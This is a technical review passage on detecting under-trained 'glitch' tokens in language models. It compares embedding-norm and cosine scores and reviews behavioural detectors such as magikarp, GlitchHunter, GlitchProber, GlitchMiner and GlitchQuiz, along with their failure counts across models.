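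Three models are too few to test this idea, because they differ in many other ways. GPT-2 small is the weakest model in the comparison and made mistakes even on ordinary words. GPT-J was trained on different text, and Land and Bartolo confirmed about three times as many under-trained tokens in it as in GPT-2 XL. Many of the 85 tokens may have been rarer in GPT-J's training data.

A reader pointed out that GPT-J's untied embeddings may also make copying harder. A tied model reads and scores a token with the same vector, so it may be able to copy a token it has hardly ever seen. An untied model uses two separate vectors and can learn the connection between them only from text that contains the token.

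A comparison within one model would avoid most of these problems. GPT-2 small would suit this because its glitch tokens lie at both extremes. If closeness to the centre caused the failures, the model should repeat "inventoryQuantity", at a distance of 5.2, more reliably than " externalToEVA", at 1.5. Rumbelow and Watkins planned to examine the correlation, but their post gives only the totals. Even a clear correlation could be misleading, since the central tokens may also be the rarest.

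Moving a vector and seeing what happens is more informative. *Mapping the semantic void* put artificial input vectors into the prompt "A typical definition of '...' is" and had GPT-J complete it. With a vector exactly at the centroid, the model's definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". With vectors in random directions at a distance of about 1 from it, where nearly all real tokens lie, the definitions were still mostly about people who belong to groups.

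A vector at a normal distance from the centroid is therefore meaningful to GPT-J only if it also points in a direction the model has learned to interpret. Real tokens could be displaced somewhat without losing their meaning. As the vector for " hatred" was shifted by increasing amounts, the definition remained recognisable for a while and then became "a person who is not a member of a particular group". In GPT-J, a token at the centroid has almost no individual part, and this lack of information could explain its failures even if the location itself does no harm. It would not explain failures in GPT-2 XL, where the untrained tokens have large individual parts.

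### Very short and very long vectors in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in 2025, is a much newer example. It has separate input and output tables. The norms below are for its input vectors, apparently from the 120-billion-parameter version.

About 936 tokens form a separate group with norms of around 2. They are mainly reserved placeholders and bytes that UTF-8 does not use. The tokens " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "The" (233.2) are at the other extreme. This gap is consistent with weight decay shrinking the vectors of unseen tokens while training lengthened the rest, but the short vectors may instead have started short and never grown, as seems to have happened in GPT-NeoX. OpenAI has not published how it applied decay to the embeddings.

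If decay was the only thing that changed the vectors in the short group, the average and spread of their norms aren't enough to estimate both the starting values and the number of training steps. For random starting vectors with $d$ entries of standard deviation $\sigma$, the norms average about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and have a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$. Decay multiplies both by the same factor, so long starting vectors with strong decay can end up with the same average and spread as short ones with weak decay.

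The longest vectors are harder to explain. Many of the English ones belong to very common words or words that a model uses when reasoning about code, such as "Let's", " logic" and " thereby". The last stage of training may have concentrated on coding problems while decay slightly shrank the other vectors. Alternatively, these tokens may have received unusually large updates throughout training. A vector's length depends on the token's frequency, the size of its updates, the decay and the order of the training stages, so distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that vary one factor at a time.

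Some of the Chinese spam phrases in the o200k vocabulary have vectors among the longest for tokens outside basic English text. A phrase that means roughly "only fine things here" has a norm of 212.4, and one from a lottery site has 207.7. These tokens are far from the centroid, and their vectors point in more similar directions than average. If they had never occurred in training, they should have been in the short group with the placeholders, so they probably did occur. This fits with GPT-5 and gpt-oss being able to translate some of them.

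These spam tokens may have such long vectors because spam pages are very repetitive. Each appearance may have pushed a token's vector in much the same direction, whereas a common word appears in many contexts whose pushes partly cancel. This is only a guess. The tokens come from a list of the longest vectors, so they don't show how long the average spam token's vector is. The same list contains many pieces of Abkhaz words, so the cause may have more to do with rare languages and repetitive pages than with spam.

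### A tight group without a fixed place

*LLM Basics* reports that unused tokens have very long vectors in OPT-125m, a small Meta model with GPT-2's vocabulary, but can have very short ones in other models. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) plotted the embeddings of Llama-2-7B-chat in two dimensions and found that most glitch tokens lay close together. They used UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so the plot is evidence of grouping but not of a central or outer position. They also counted as a glitch token any token that the model failed to repeat, spell or give the length of, so some of the grouping may come from similar kinds of strings, such as runs of punctuation, rather than from rarity.

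The most consistent sign of an untrained token is that it lies close to other untrained tokens and apart from the ordinary ones. In GPT-J, the smallest distance among the 10 million sampled pairs was 0.043, less than any token's distance from the centroid. That pair probably came from the untrained group. If so, at least some of the group's members are closer to each other than to the centroid, and the group is slightly off-centre even in GPT-J, the model where it looks most central.

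Whether the vectors of rare tokens are close in distance or in direction depends on the embedding table. In gpt-oss, two input vectors of length 2 can be at most 4 apart, which is tiny when other vectors are over 200 long. But if these short vectors are random initial vectors that shrank during training, they point in unrelated directions, and cosine distance would not show them as a group. Cosine distance should work better for output vectors and tied vectors, which training pushes in a common direction.

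The clustering also occurs in models with a separate input table, such as GPT-J and gpt-oss, though probably for a different reason than in models with tied embeddings. One reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's first post had predicted that it would not, because they thought it was an artefact of tied embeddings. Tokens that did appear in training, even rarely, can lie outside the cluster, as the shop strings in GPT-2 small and the spam phrases in gpt-oss do.

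The vectors of rare tokens in GPT-2 XL are roughly where the theory predicts. Land and Bartolo expect training to move untrained tokens away from the mean output vector, and the experiments with Adam described earlier produced longer vectors for rarer tokens in tied models. By that standard, GPT-2 small is the exception, even though it has the same design, vocabulary and training text as GPT-2 XL.

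Two things differ between these models. The ordinary tokens are more spread out in the small one, with an average distance from the centroid of 3.39 compared with 1.84, and its untrained group is closer to the centroid, at 1.53 compared with 3.33. Neither difference could produce the reversal alone. If only the spread had changed, the group would still be closer than average in GPT-2 XL, at 1.53 compared with 1.84. If only the group had moved, it would be at an average distance, at 3.33 compared with 3.39. (This assumes that distances in the two models are on the same scale, which is uncertain because they trained separately.)

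Part of the difference might come from measuring the wrong vectors. The same reader noted that one can apply the learned multipliers in GPT-2's final normalisation to the output vectors instead of the final state, which gives the vectors the model effectively uses for prediction. The norms before and after this change are closely correlated for most tokens, but not for the rare ones. Rumbelow and Watkins measured the vectors without the multipliers. The weights are public, so it would be easy to repeat the measurement with them. This might show the untrained tokens of both models on the same side.

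If it doesn't, the cause must lie in training. Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to compare versions of the models saved at different stages of training, but OpenAI released only the finished ones. Training new models in both sizes and saving them at regular intervals would show whether the untrained group starts near the centroid in both and moves outwards only in the larger one.

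## Ranking suspect tokens from the model's weights

An auditor only needs a score that puts all the untrained tokens at one end of a list, even though these tokens have no fixed place among the embeddings. Land and Bartolo published such a score in 2024, together with a prompt test for the most suspicious tokens. Several groups have since run their software, magikarp, or applied the same idea to newer models.

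### The procedure

The auditor needs the model's weights and its tokenizer, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Decode and re-encode every token, and set aside those that are unreachable or contain only part of a character. A prompt can't reliably include these tokens, so step 5 would not work on them.
2. Check whether the model has tied or untied embeddings, and score the remaining tokens with the matching formula below.
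3. Sort the tokens by score.
4. Take the lowest 2% as candidates.
5. Give the model three prompts for each candidate, with a repetitive pattern that makes the candidate the obvious next token. If the highest of the three probabilities for that token is below 1%, count it as under-trained.

In an untied model, the score of token $i$ is the norm of its input vector $e_i$:

$$s_i = \|e_i\|.$$

A low score suggests that weight decay shrank the vector and that few updates, or none, lengthened it again.

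In a tied model, the output push changes every vector at every step, so an unseen token's vector need not be short. The score relies on direction instead. The auditor picks a set $R$ of tokens that certainly never occurred in training, such as padding entries beyond the end of the tokenizer's vocabulary, and averages their output vectors to get a reference vector $r$. The score is the cosine distance to that reference:

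$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} w_j, \qquad s_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot r}{\|w_i\|\,\|r\|}.$$

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give good evidence for using different formulas. They trained four small models with 500 vocabulary entries that never occurred in the data. With untied embeddings and weight decay, the input vectors of all 500 shrank to about 41% of their starting length, as the decay formula predicts. The vectors kept a normal length when the embeddings were tied or exempt from decay.

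They also surveyed 291 repositories of open models for input vectors with a norm below $10^{-6}$. Tokens that the tokenizer can produce had such vectors in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. Another 25 repositories had vectors this short only for padding or unreachable tokens, which shows why step 1 matters.

### A small example of the cosine score

Suppose that a tied model has two dimensions and two placeholders that never occurred in training, with the vectors (−3, 1) and (−1, 1). Their mean is $r = (-2, 1)$. Three of the tokens below have the same vectors as in the earlier softmax example, and the other two are new:

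| Token | Vector | Norm | Cosine score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| " TheNitrome" | (−6, 2) | 6.32 | 0.01 |
| " attRot" | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.05 |
| " cat" | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| " the" | (0.2, −0.3) | 0.36 | 1.87 |
| " dog" | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.89 |

For " attRot", the dot product with $r$ is 2 + 1 = 3, and the product of the two norms is $\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{5} \approx 3.16$. The score is therefore 1 − 3/3.16, or about 0.05. Sorting by norm would rank " the" as the most suspicious token and " TheNitrome" as the least.

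Real tied models can have the same problem. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found that the shortest vectors in the smallest GPT-2 model tend to belong to frequent tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 97 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 by prompting, but only 50 of them have vectors in the shortest tenth of the vocabulary. That is well above the ten or so expected by chance, but checking only that tenth would still miss about half of them. In Gemma 4, every vector has the same length by construction, so length can't be used to rank tokens.

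### Validation on OLMo

Land and Bartolo tested the norm score on OLMo v1.7, an untied model whose training data was public, so they could compare each token's score with how often the token occurred in training. The scores followed the counts across ten orders of magnitude.

They then checked how many under-trained tokens the 2% limit would miss. The prompts confirmed 175 of the 993 candidates and 191 of all 49,575 testable tokens, so testing only the candidates found about 92% of the tokens that fail the prompt test. The failure rate was 17.6% among the candidates and about 0.03% among the rest. (Their overview of all models lists 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo instead of 175.)

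This is a strong result, but OLMo v1.7 is a favourable case because its developers applied weight decay to all the embeddings. The test also detects only severe failures. A token passes if the model succeeds on any one of three prompts, and a probability of 5% counts as a success even if an ordinary token would get nearly 100%. Broader tests of behaviour find many more failures.

Liu and colleagues provide a second check with OLMoE, a related open model. The model has 251 input vectors with norms below $10^{-6}$, and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training data. The vectors for all tokens that did occur have norms between 0.11 and 0.60.

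The sample is about 1/14,000 of the text that OLMoE trained on, so a token could be absent from it and still have occurred thousands of times in training. The norms are better evidence of whether a token occurred in training. For 250 of the 251 tokens, they lie between $3.23 \times 10^{-12}$ and $3.50 \times 10^{-12}$, roughly what weight decay alone would leave after the model's 1.2 million training steps. Even one update late in training would have made a vector far longer.

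The remaining vector has a norm of $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Its token may have occurred partway through training, after which the vector shrank again. When decay is this strong, a very short vector may reflect both how often a token occurred and how long ago it last did.

### Confirmed tokens and the 2% limit

Land and Bartolo ran the procedure on many models, with very different results:

| Model | Embeddings | Candidates | Confirmed | Share of candidates |
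| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX | untied | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| GPT-J | untied | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | untied | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

Some of this variation reflects how well the tokenizer's training text matched the model's. The number of candidates, always about 2% of the vocabulary, also limits the counts. In GPT-NeoX, 99% of the candidates passed the test, so there are probably few under-trained tokens past the cut-off. In Qwen1.5 32B, most candidates failed, and many more tokens just past the cut-off would probably fail too. In such cases, an auditor should continue through the list until failures become rare.

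The limit matters even more in *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026), which reports training small tied models on program code, each with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. The prompts confirmed 640 of 646 candidates with an ordinary BPE tokenizer, and 44 with a tokenizer designed to avoid strings specific to a few projects. The real difference is probably larger, because the first count could not have exceeded 646.

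A pruning experiment on the same tokenizers supports this. Chizhov and colleagues removed tokens from the ordinary vocabulary, starting with the most suspicious. The first 2,000 removals did not affect how compactly the tokenizer encoded new code, so these tokens were nearly useless for encoding. The prompts had tested only the 646 most suspicious.

The same group also looked at which tokens rank lowest in larger code models. In Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, 93% of the lowest-scoring 2% of tokens are words or characters in non-Latin scripts. In StarCoder2 3B, the largest category is whole or partial names of variables and functions, at 44%. These tokens are only candidates, and some may work normally.

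### When weight decay does not shrink the vectors

The norm score can fail for untied models trained without weight decay on the embeddings, such as OLMo v1 and OLMo 2, because unseen tokens keep their random starting vectors. If such a vector has 4,096 entries with a typical size of 0.02, its norm is about 1.28, which could fall mid-range for ordinary tokens.

Liu and colleagues found no reachable vectors shorter than $10^{-6}$ in any of the OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 models they surveyed. These models may still have untrained tokens, because without weight decay the vectors would not have shrunk that far. For untied models like these, the auditor can apply the cosine score to the output table instead, because the output push does not depend on decay.

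Even with decay, no single cut-off suits every model. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured input norms in four recent open models. As a baseline they used padding entries, or reserved placeholders where a model had no padding:

| Model | Median norm of unused entries | Median norm of ordinary tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
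| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |

A cut-off of $10^{-6}$ would miss the unused entries in the first three models, even though those entries are clearly separate from the ordinary tokens. An auditor should compare each token with known unused entries from the same model.

The baseline can also be misleading. In MiniCPM5-2B, 478 reserved placeholders have input vectors of exactly zero, probably because the developers set them that way. The tokens for the 13 bytes that UTF-8 never uses have norms of 0.03 to 0.33 there, so an auditor who treated only zero vectors as untrained would miss all 13.

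Zhang, Tong and colleagues also show that the norm can be useful for tokens that the prompts cannot test. They examined the 128 byte tokens that can only represent parts of characters. In all four models, only the 13 impossible bytes had unusually short vectors. Some of the other bytes never occurred in the 540 MB of public text that the researchers encoded, but their norms show that the models had trained on them.

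### Frequent tokens with short vectors

The norm sometimes rises with frequency only up to a point, then falls. In Qwen3.5-9B, the median norm peaks at 0.96 for tokens that occur about once in 180,000 tokens of text, and drops to 0.79 for those that occur about once in 560. The peak is at a different frequency in Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same vocabulary, so an auditor can't use the same curve to convert norms into frequencies for both models. The drop hardly affects the search for untrained tokens in these models, because untrained tokens have much shorter vectors than frequent ones.

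This problem could be bigger in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to Quemy, the correlation between norm and frequency is −0.29, and the shortest vectors belong to frequent tokens, even though the embeddings are untied. Frequent tokens may therefore fill much of the lowest 2%. Prompting would rule them out, but any under-trained tokens they displaced from the list would go untested.

### Choosing the reference tokens

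The cosine score has a different weakness, since it requires tokens known to be unused. Padding entries are the safest choice because the tokenizer can't produce them. GPT-2 and Gemma 4 have no padding, but in GPT-2 the bytes that UTF-8 never uses can serve instead. In models with neither, an auditor may have to rely on reserved placeholders, which may have occurred in training despite their names.

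A reference token that did occur in training will pull the mean away from the direction of the untrained tokens. A large reference set reduces the effect of one such mistake, unless the vectors are copies of each other. MiniCPM5-2B's 478 placeholders all have the same output vector, so averaging them gives no more information than using one.

Developers can avoid this problem by adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training, as a reference. *MUTANT* (2025) added a small set of them to tied models based on Llama 3.2 1B and treated the tokens nearest to the dummy tokens' mean as suspects. It used these models to compare two tokenizers trained on the same text, and the one that included multi-word tokens had far fewer suspects. This comparison relies on the score alone, so it would be more convincing if the prompt test were used as well.

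Chizhov and colleagues reserved three unused tokens in each model for the same purpose. They write that these tokens' vectors do not change during training, but in a tied model the output push does change them, which makes their mean useful as a reference.

### Tokens that occur only as input

The prompts test whether the model can produce a token, which is a poor measure of how often the token has appeared in the model's input. Jamba's start-of-text marker had often appeared in its input, but an auditor who looked only at the test result would wrongly call the marker's input vector under-trained.

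In an untied model, comparing the two tables can reveal such cases. An input vector of normal length and an output vector close to the untrained reference suggest a token that often appears in the model's input but that the model never has to predict. Output vector length is much less useful. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input vectors and found that 92% of them had output vectors at least 30% of the median length.

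Further training can also change the result. In the base version of Kimi-Linear-48B, the marker that opens a user's turn has a near-zero input vector. The survey found no reachable tokens with vectors that short in the instruction-tuned version, whose training presumably included many conversations. An auditor should therefore score the exact version that people will use.

### Under-trained tokens with long vectors

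The norm score flags only tokens with the shortest vectors. In gpt-oss, some spam phrases have vectors among the longest, so they would rank among the least suspicious tokens even if the model handled them badly. Running the prompts on the longest 2% as well would double the computation, which would still be small compared with testing the whole vocabulary.

The cosine score ignores length, so long vectors are less of a problem for it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the longest output vectors in GPT-2 belong to rare tokens, including known glitch tokens. Longer vectors also tend to have more negative dot products with the constant that GPT-2's final normalisation adds to every final state. This fits Land and Bartolo's idea that the model uses a constant to keep the logits of unused tokens low.

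If a tied model has no reference tokens, the auditor might use that constant instead, ranking tokens by how directly their vectors point away from it. This would work only if the model's final normalisation adds such a constant, and in many recent models it does not.

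## Testing tokens by behaviour, and how many fail

A score based on the embeddings can miss tokens that the model handles badly but whose vectors look normal. Testing every token directly avoids this problem but is slow. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) report in *GlitchProber* that a full test took about 10 hours for Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32,000 tokens, and 60 hours for Gemma-2b-it, which has 256,000.

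Several groups have therefore built tools that predict which tokens will fail and test only those. The tools define failure differently, which explains most of the disagreement about how common glitch tokens are.

### Searching in clusters

GlitchHunter, the tool that Li and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that glitch tokens lie close together among the embeddings. A failure in one area then suggests that there are more nearby. The search works as follows:

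1. Link every token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer pairs.
2. Divide this network into many small clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest.
3. Test a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster, and discard the clusters in which none fail.
4. Repeat the process with the remaining tokens until no more clusters drop out, then report the tokens that are left.

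The test has three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it with hyphens and giving its length. Each prompt includes three worked examples. A token counts as a glitch if the model fails any task.

On eight models, GlitchHunter found 63.2% of the glitch tokens on average (its recall), and 99.4% of the tokens it reported were glitches (its precision). The run times listed for the eight models average 83 minutes, compared with 365 minutes for testing every token. One baseline used k-means and reported the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space. Its recall was 24% and its precision 30%, so closeness to the centre is informative but is a poor way to detect glitch tokens by itself.

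Some of these figures look unreliable. Another baseline picked half of the vocabulary at random, which should find about half of the glitch tokens, but its reported recall is 39%. The results also imply exactly 349 glitch tokens in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Two models are unlikely to fail on the same number of tokens by chance, so the researchers may have used one list for both.

GlitchHunter tends to miss glitch tokens that are scattered among normal ones. Suppose a cluster has 60 tokens, six of them glitches. A 5% sample is three tokens, and there is about a 72% chance that none of the three is a glitch. If so, the tool would discard the whole cluster.

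### Looking for signs inside the model

Zhang and colleagues looked at what happens inside the model instead. They recorded its attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier tokens, and values from its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. In Llama-2-7b-chat, both differed between glitch tokens and normal ones, most strongly in the later layers. GlitchProber uses these differences to screen the vocabulary:

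1. Ask the model to repeat a random 10% of its tokens, and label each one by the result.
2. Record the internal values for these tokens, and compress them to 75 numbers per token.
3. Train a classifier on the labelled tokens to separate the failures from the rest.
4. Run every other token through the model once, and classify it by its internal values.
5. Ask the model to repeat each suspect, and clear those that it repeats correctly.

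This saves time because step 4 needs only one pass through the model, whereas a written answer takes about 20. On five models, GlitchProber took 89 minutes on average and found 64.5% of the glitch tokens. GlitchHunter took 473 minutes and found 26.5%. GlitchProber's precision was 100%, but step 5 guarantees this, since the study defined a glitch token as one that fails the same repetition prompt. (The abstract gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86. In the main comparison it is 0.78.)

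The classifier still missed more than a third of the failing tokens, and more training examples hardly helped. Labelling 70% of Llama-2-7b-chat's vocabulary instead of 10% raised recall only from 69% to 78%. Some failing tokens probably produce internal values much like those of normal tokens.

GlitchHunter's recall is low in this comparison partly because the comparison uses a broader definition of a glitch token. On Llama-2-7b-chat, GlitchHunter found 1,955 glitch tokens, more than the 1,494 in its original evaluation, but its recall fell from 65% to 30%. Li and colleagues had labelled about 2,300 of the model's tokens as glitches using three tasks, while Zhang and colleagues labelled 6,425 using a single prompt.

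### Searching for uncertain predictions

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model's next prediction uncertain. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token $t$ and supplies the beginning of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark. The next token should therefore be $t$ itself. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction,

$$H(t) = -\sum_v p(v \mid t)\,\log p(v \mid t),$$

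where $p(v \mid t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ after this prompt. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token, and it is highest if every token is equally likely.

Calculating the entropy for the whole vocabulary would take about as long as testing every token, so GlitchMiner estimates it for a few tokens at a time:

1. Choose a starting token $c$, and find its 32 nearest neighbours among the embeddings.
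2. Estimate each neighbour's entropy from the slope of the entropy at $c$.
3. Test the eight neighbours with the highest estimates.
4. Calculate the actual entropy of these eight, and continue from the one with the highest value.

The estimate in step 2 is

$$\hat H(t) = H(c) + \nabla H(c)\cdot(e_t - e_c),$$

where $e_t$ and $e_c$ are the two input vectors. For example, let $H(c)$ be 4 and the slope (0.5, −1). For a neighbour that differs from $c$ by (0.2, −0.3), the estimate is 4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 4.4. The slope may be quite different farther away, which is why the search considers only near neighbours.

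A token counts as a glitch if it fails to be the model's most probable next token in all three of the prompts that Wu and colleagues use. They compared the tools by how many such tokens each found in its first 1,000 and 2,000 candidates. GlitchMiner found the most on average over ten models, but magikarp, which ranks tokens by their embeddings, was close behind and sometimes ahead:

| Model | magikarp, first 1,000 | GlitchMiner, first 1,000 | magikarp, first 2,000 | GlitchMiner, first 2,000 |
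| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 554 | 612 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchHunter found an average of only 83 glitch tokens in its first 2,000 tests, but this measure may understate its performance. It has to sample the whole vocabulary before it can narrow the search, and a 5% sample of 32,000 tokens takes 1,600 tests. If these counted towards the limit, only 400 tests were left for the narrower search.

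Entropy measures how uncertain a model is, regardless of whether it is right. Suppose only four next tokens are possible. If the model gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17, even if the likely token is wrong. If it gives each 25%, the entropy is 1.39. ChatGPT very reliably replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", which looks like a confident mistake, and a search for high entropy could easily miss it.

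Wu and colleagues present their method as an alternative to searching for patterns in the embeddings, but it still moves from each token to its neighbours. Detection fell sharply when they let the search move beyond neighbours. They attribute the drop to less accurate entropy estimates. Another possible reason is that the neighbours of a glitch token are often glitch tokens too, as GlitchHunter assumes. Testing the neighbours of each confirmed glitch token without using entropy would show how much the entropy adds.

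### Three tasks for the whole vocabulary

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced GlitchQuiz in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It uses the same three kinds of task as GlitchHunter, with more varied prompts, and according to the abstract, it surpasses existing detectors. In their later work on GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues used the tasks to test every vocabulary entry in ten models. The model had to repeat each token exactly, and a token again counted as a glitch if the model failed any one task.

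An appendix gives the number of failures under two narrower definitions as well. As shares of each vocabulary, they are:

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
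| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 7.0% | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 8.6% | 12.4% | 15.8% |

Testing every token avoids skipping any that fail, but the tasks don't test meaning. A model could repeat, spell and count a token correctly and still misunderstand it.

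The test conditions also made some failures more likely. The Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, although working step by step would probably help with spelling and counting. Answers were limited to 64 tokens, so a model that used one token for each letter and each separator could not finish spelling a string of more than 32 characters.

The labels seem to matter in practice. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and gave the models three everyday tasks: answering a question about the thing named, copying text exactly and completing a name in program code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. Ordinary tokens cause some errors too, so the failure rate for tokens that passed the quiz would be a useful comparison.

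### Four counts for one model

Land and Bartolo estimate that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of a vocabulary. The three-task rates in the table are more than ten times higher. Llama 2 7B shows how much the test matters, because four groups have examined it:

| Source | What counts as a failure | Failures | Share of vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land and Bartolo | probability below 1% in all three prompts | 20 of 639 tested | 0.06% |
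| Wu and colleagues | not the top prediction in any of three prompts | 532 of 2,000 tested | at least 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues | wrong answer in any of three tasks | about 2,300 | 7.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | wrong answer to one repetition prompt | 6,425 | 20.1% |

(Land and Bartolo seem to have tested the base model, and the others the chat version.)

Zhang and colleagues found the highest count by testing repetition alone. They used one prompt without worked examples and found nearly three times as many failures as Li and colleagues did with three tasks. The wording of a prompt and the scoring of its answers can therefore affect the count more than the number of tasks does.

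The first two rows differ partly because Wu and colleagues tested more tokens, but their test is also easier to fail. If the model gives a token a probability of 30% and another token 40%, the first token fails their test but easily passes Land and Bartolo's. When Wu and colleagues tested the first 1,000 tokens in magikarp's ranking, 100 failed.

### What the gap consists of

The appendix to GlitchPatch makes it possible to divide the forty-fold gap for Llama 3 into two parts.

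Across the ten models, 15–29% of the detected tokens fail only the length task. Excluding these reduces the count for Llama-3.1-8B from 22,026 to 16,579, and also excluding tokens that fail spelling but not repetition reduces it to 11,733. That is still 21 times the 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. The extra tasks therefore increase the count by a factor of about 1.9, and the rest of the gap comes from different ways of testing repetition.

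The way a study combines its tests can greatly change how many tokens it counts as glitches. Suppose that a model fails each of three tests for 5% of its tokens, and that the failures are independent. If one failure is enough, 14.3% of the vocabulary counts as glitches, but if a token has to fail all three tests, only one token in 8,000 does. The difference will be smaller in practice because real failures are not independent. GlitchQuiz counts tokens that fail any test, while Land and Bartolo count only those that fail every test. Land and Bartolo also use repetitive prompts, which make the right answer easy.

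Exact matching adds failures that have little to do with training, such as a missing leading space. In Li and colleagues' study, tokens without any letters accounted for about 80% of GPT-3.5-turbo's repetition failures and 72% of GPT-4's. Prompts usually put the string in quotation marks, which makes it hard to tell where a string of punctuation begins and ends. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 a token consisting of punctuation and a line break, it replied that the string was empty.

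Land and Bartolo also leave out tokens that ordinary text cannot produce or that contain only part of a character, while GlitchPatch's figures cover the whole vocabulary. This makes little difference for Llama 3. The 2,540 candidates were about 2% of the testable tokens, so Land and Bartolo must have excluded only about 1,300. Even if the model failed to repeat all of these, they would make up about a ninth of the 11,733.

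They tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, which is another reason their own count is probably too low. This limit missed few failing tokens in OLMo, but 22% of the candidates failed in Llama 3 8B, so many more of its untested tokens may fail too.

Rarity can't explain most of the failures in the broader counts. Li and colleagues measured how often their glitch tokens occur in three collections of instructions and conversations, and found that they made up between 2% and 3.4% of all tokens on average. For Vicuna-13b, a fine-tuned version of Llama, about 1,560 glitch tokens make up 4.9% of the vocabulary and 3.9% of the text in the largest collection, so the average glitch token is almost as common there as the average token. A few very frequent tokens may account for much of this, but those are certainly not under-trained.

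The failures also differ between closely related models. Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-2-13b-chat have the same vocabulary and training data, but only about a third of the tokens that failed in either model failed in both. If most tokens failed because they were rare in the training data, the two models should have many more failures in common.

Land and Bartolo's range is therefore the better estimate of how many tokens are severely under-trained, although it is probably somewhat low. The rates of 12–20% are the share of tokens on which a model makes at least one mistake in three short tasks. For repetition alone, the share is 7–10% with GlitchQuiz's prompt, and it might be much lower if a token counted only if it failed several different prompts.

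### Miscounting letters and failing to repeat

Tang and colleagues count it as a glitch when a model gives the wrong length for a token. They defend this by noting that the models give the right length for at least 80–88% of the tokens in their vocabularies. If the models were simply bad at counting characters, they should fail much more often, so the failures seem to depend on the token.

Miscounting is also plausibly linked to under-training, since the model can learn a token's spelling only from its training text. A moderately rare token's vectors might hold enough information for the model to repeat it but not enough to spell it or count its characters. Miscounting would then be a mild form of the same fault. Most failures disappear when GlitchPatch gives the model the same string as several smaller tokens, which fits this view.

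But smaller tokens would make counting easier even if the original token were well trained. A high success rate doesn't show that training is the problem either, because tokens differ in length as well as frequency. A model may count the characters in " the" correctly and miscount those in a long word it has seen millions of times. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", though it had probably seen the word often.

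The figures for small and large models of the same family are more informative. Each pair in the table below has the same vocabulary and probably similar training text, so a rare token should be about equally rare for both models. If a type of failure becomes much less common in the larger model, it probably has more to do with general ability than with rarity:

| Type of failure | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Gemma 4, E4B to 31B |
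| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | 11,733 to 10,049 (−14%) | 23,464 to 21,740 (−7%) |
| Spelling but not repetition | 4,846 to 3,439 (−29%) | 11,688 to 7,820 (−33%) |
| Length only | 5,447 to 2,390 (−56%) | 13,135 to 6,485 (−51%) |

The larger models make about half as many mistakes that involve only length, but almost as many repetition mistakes. This suggests that the two are mostly different faults, with spelling somewhere in between. Some of the persistent repetition failures may come from prompts that are ambiguous for any model, such as those with punctuation in quotation marks.

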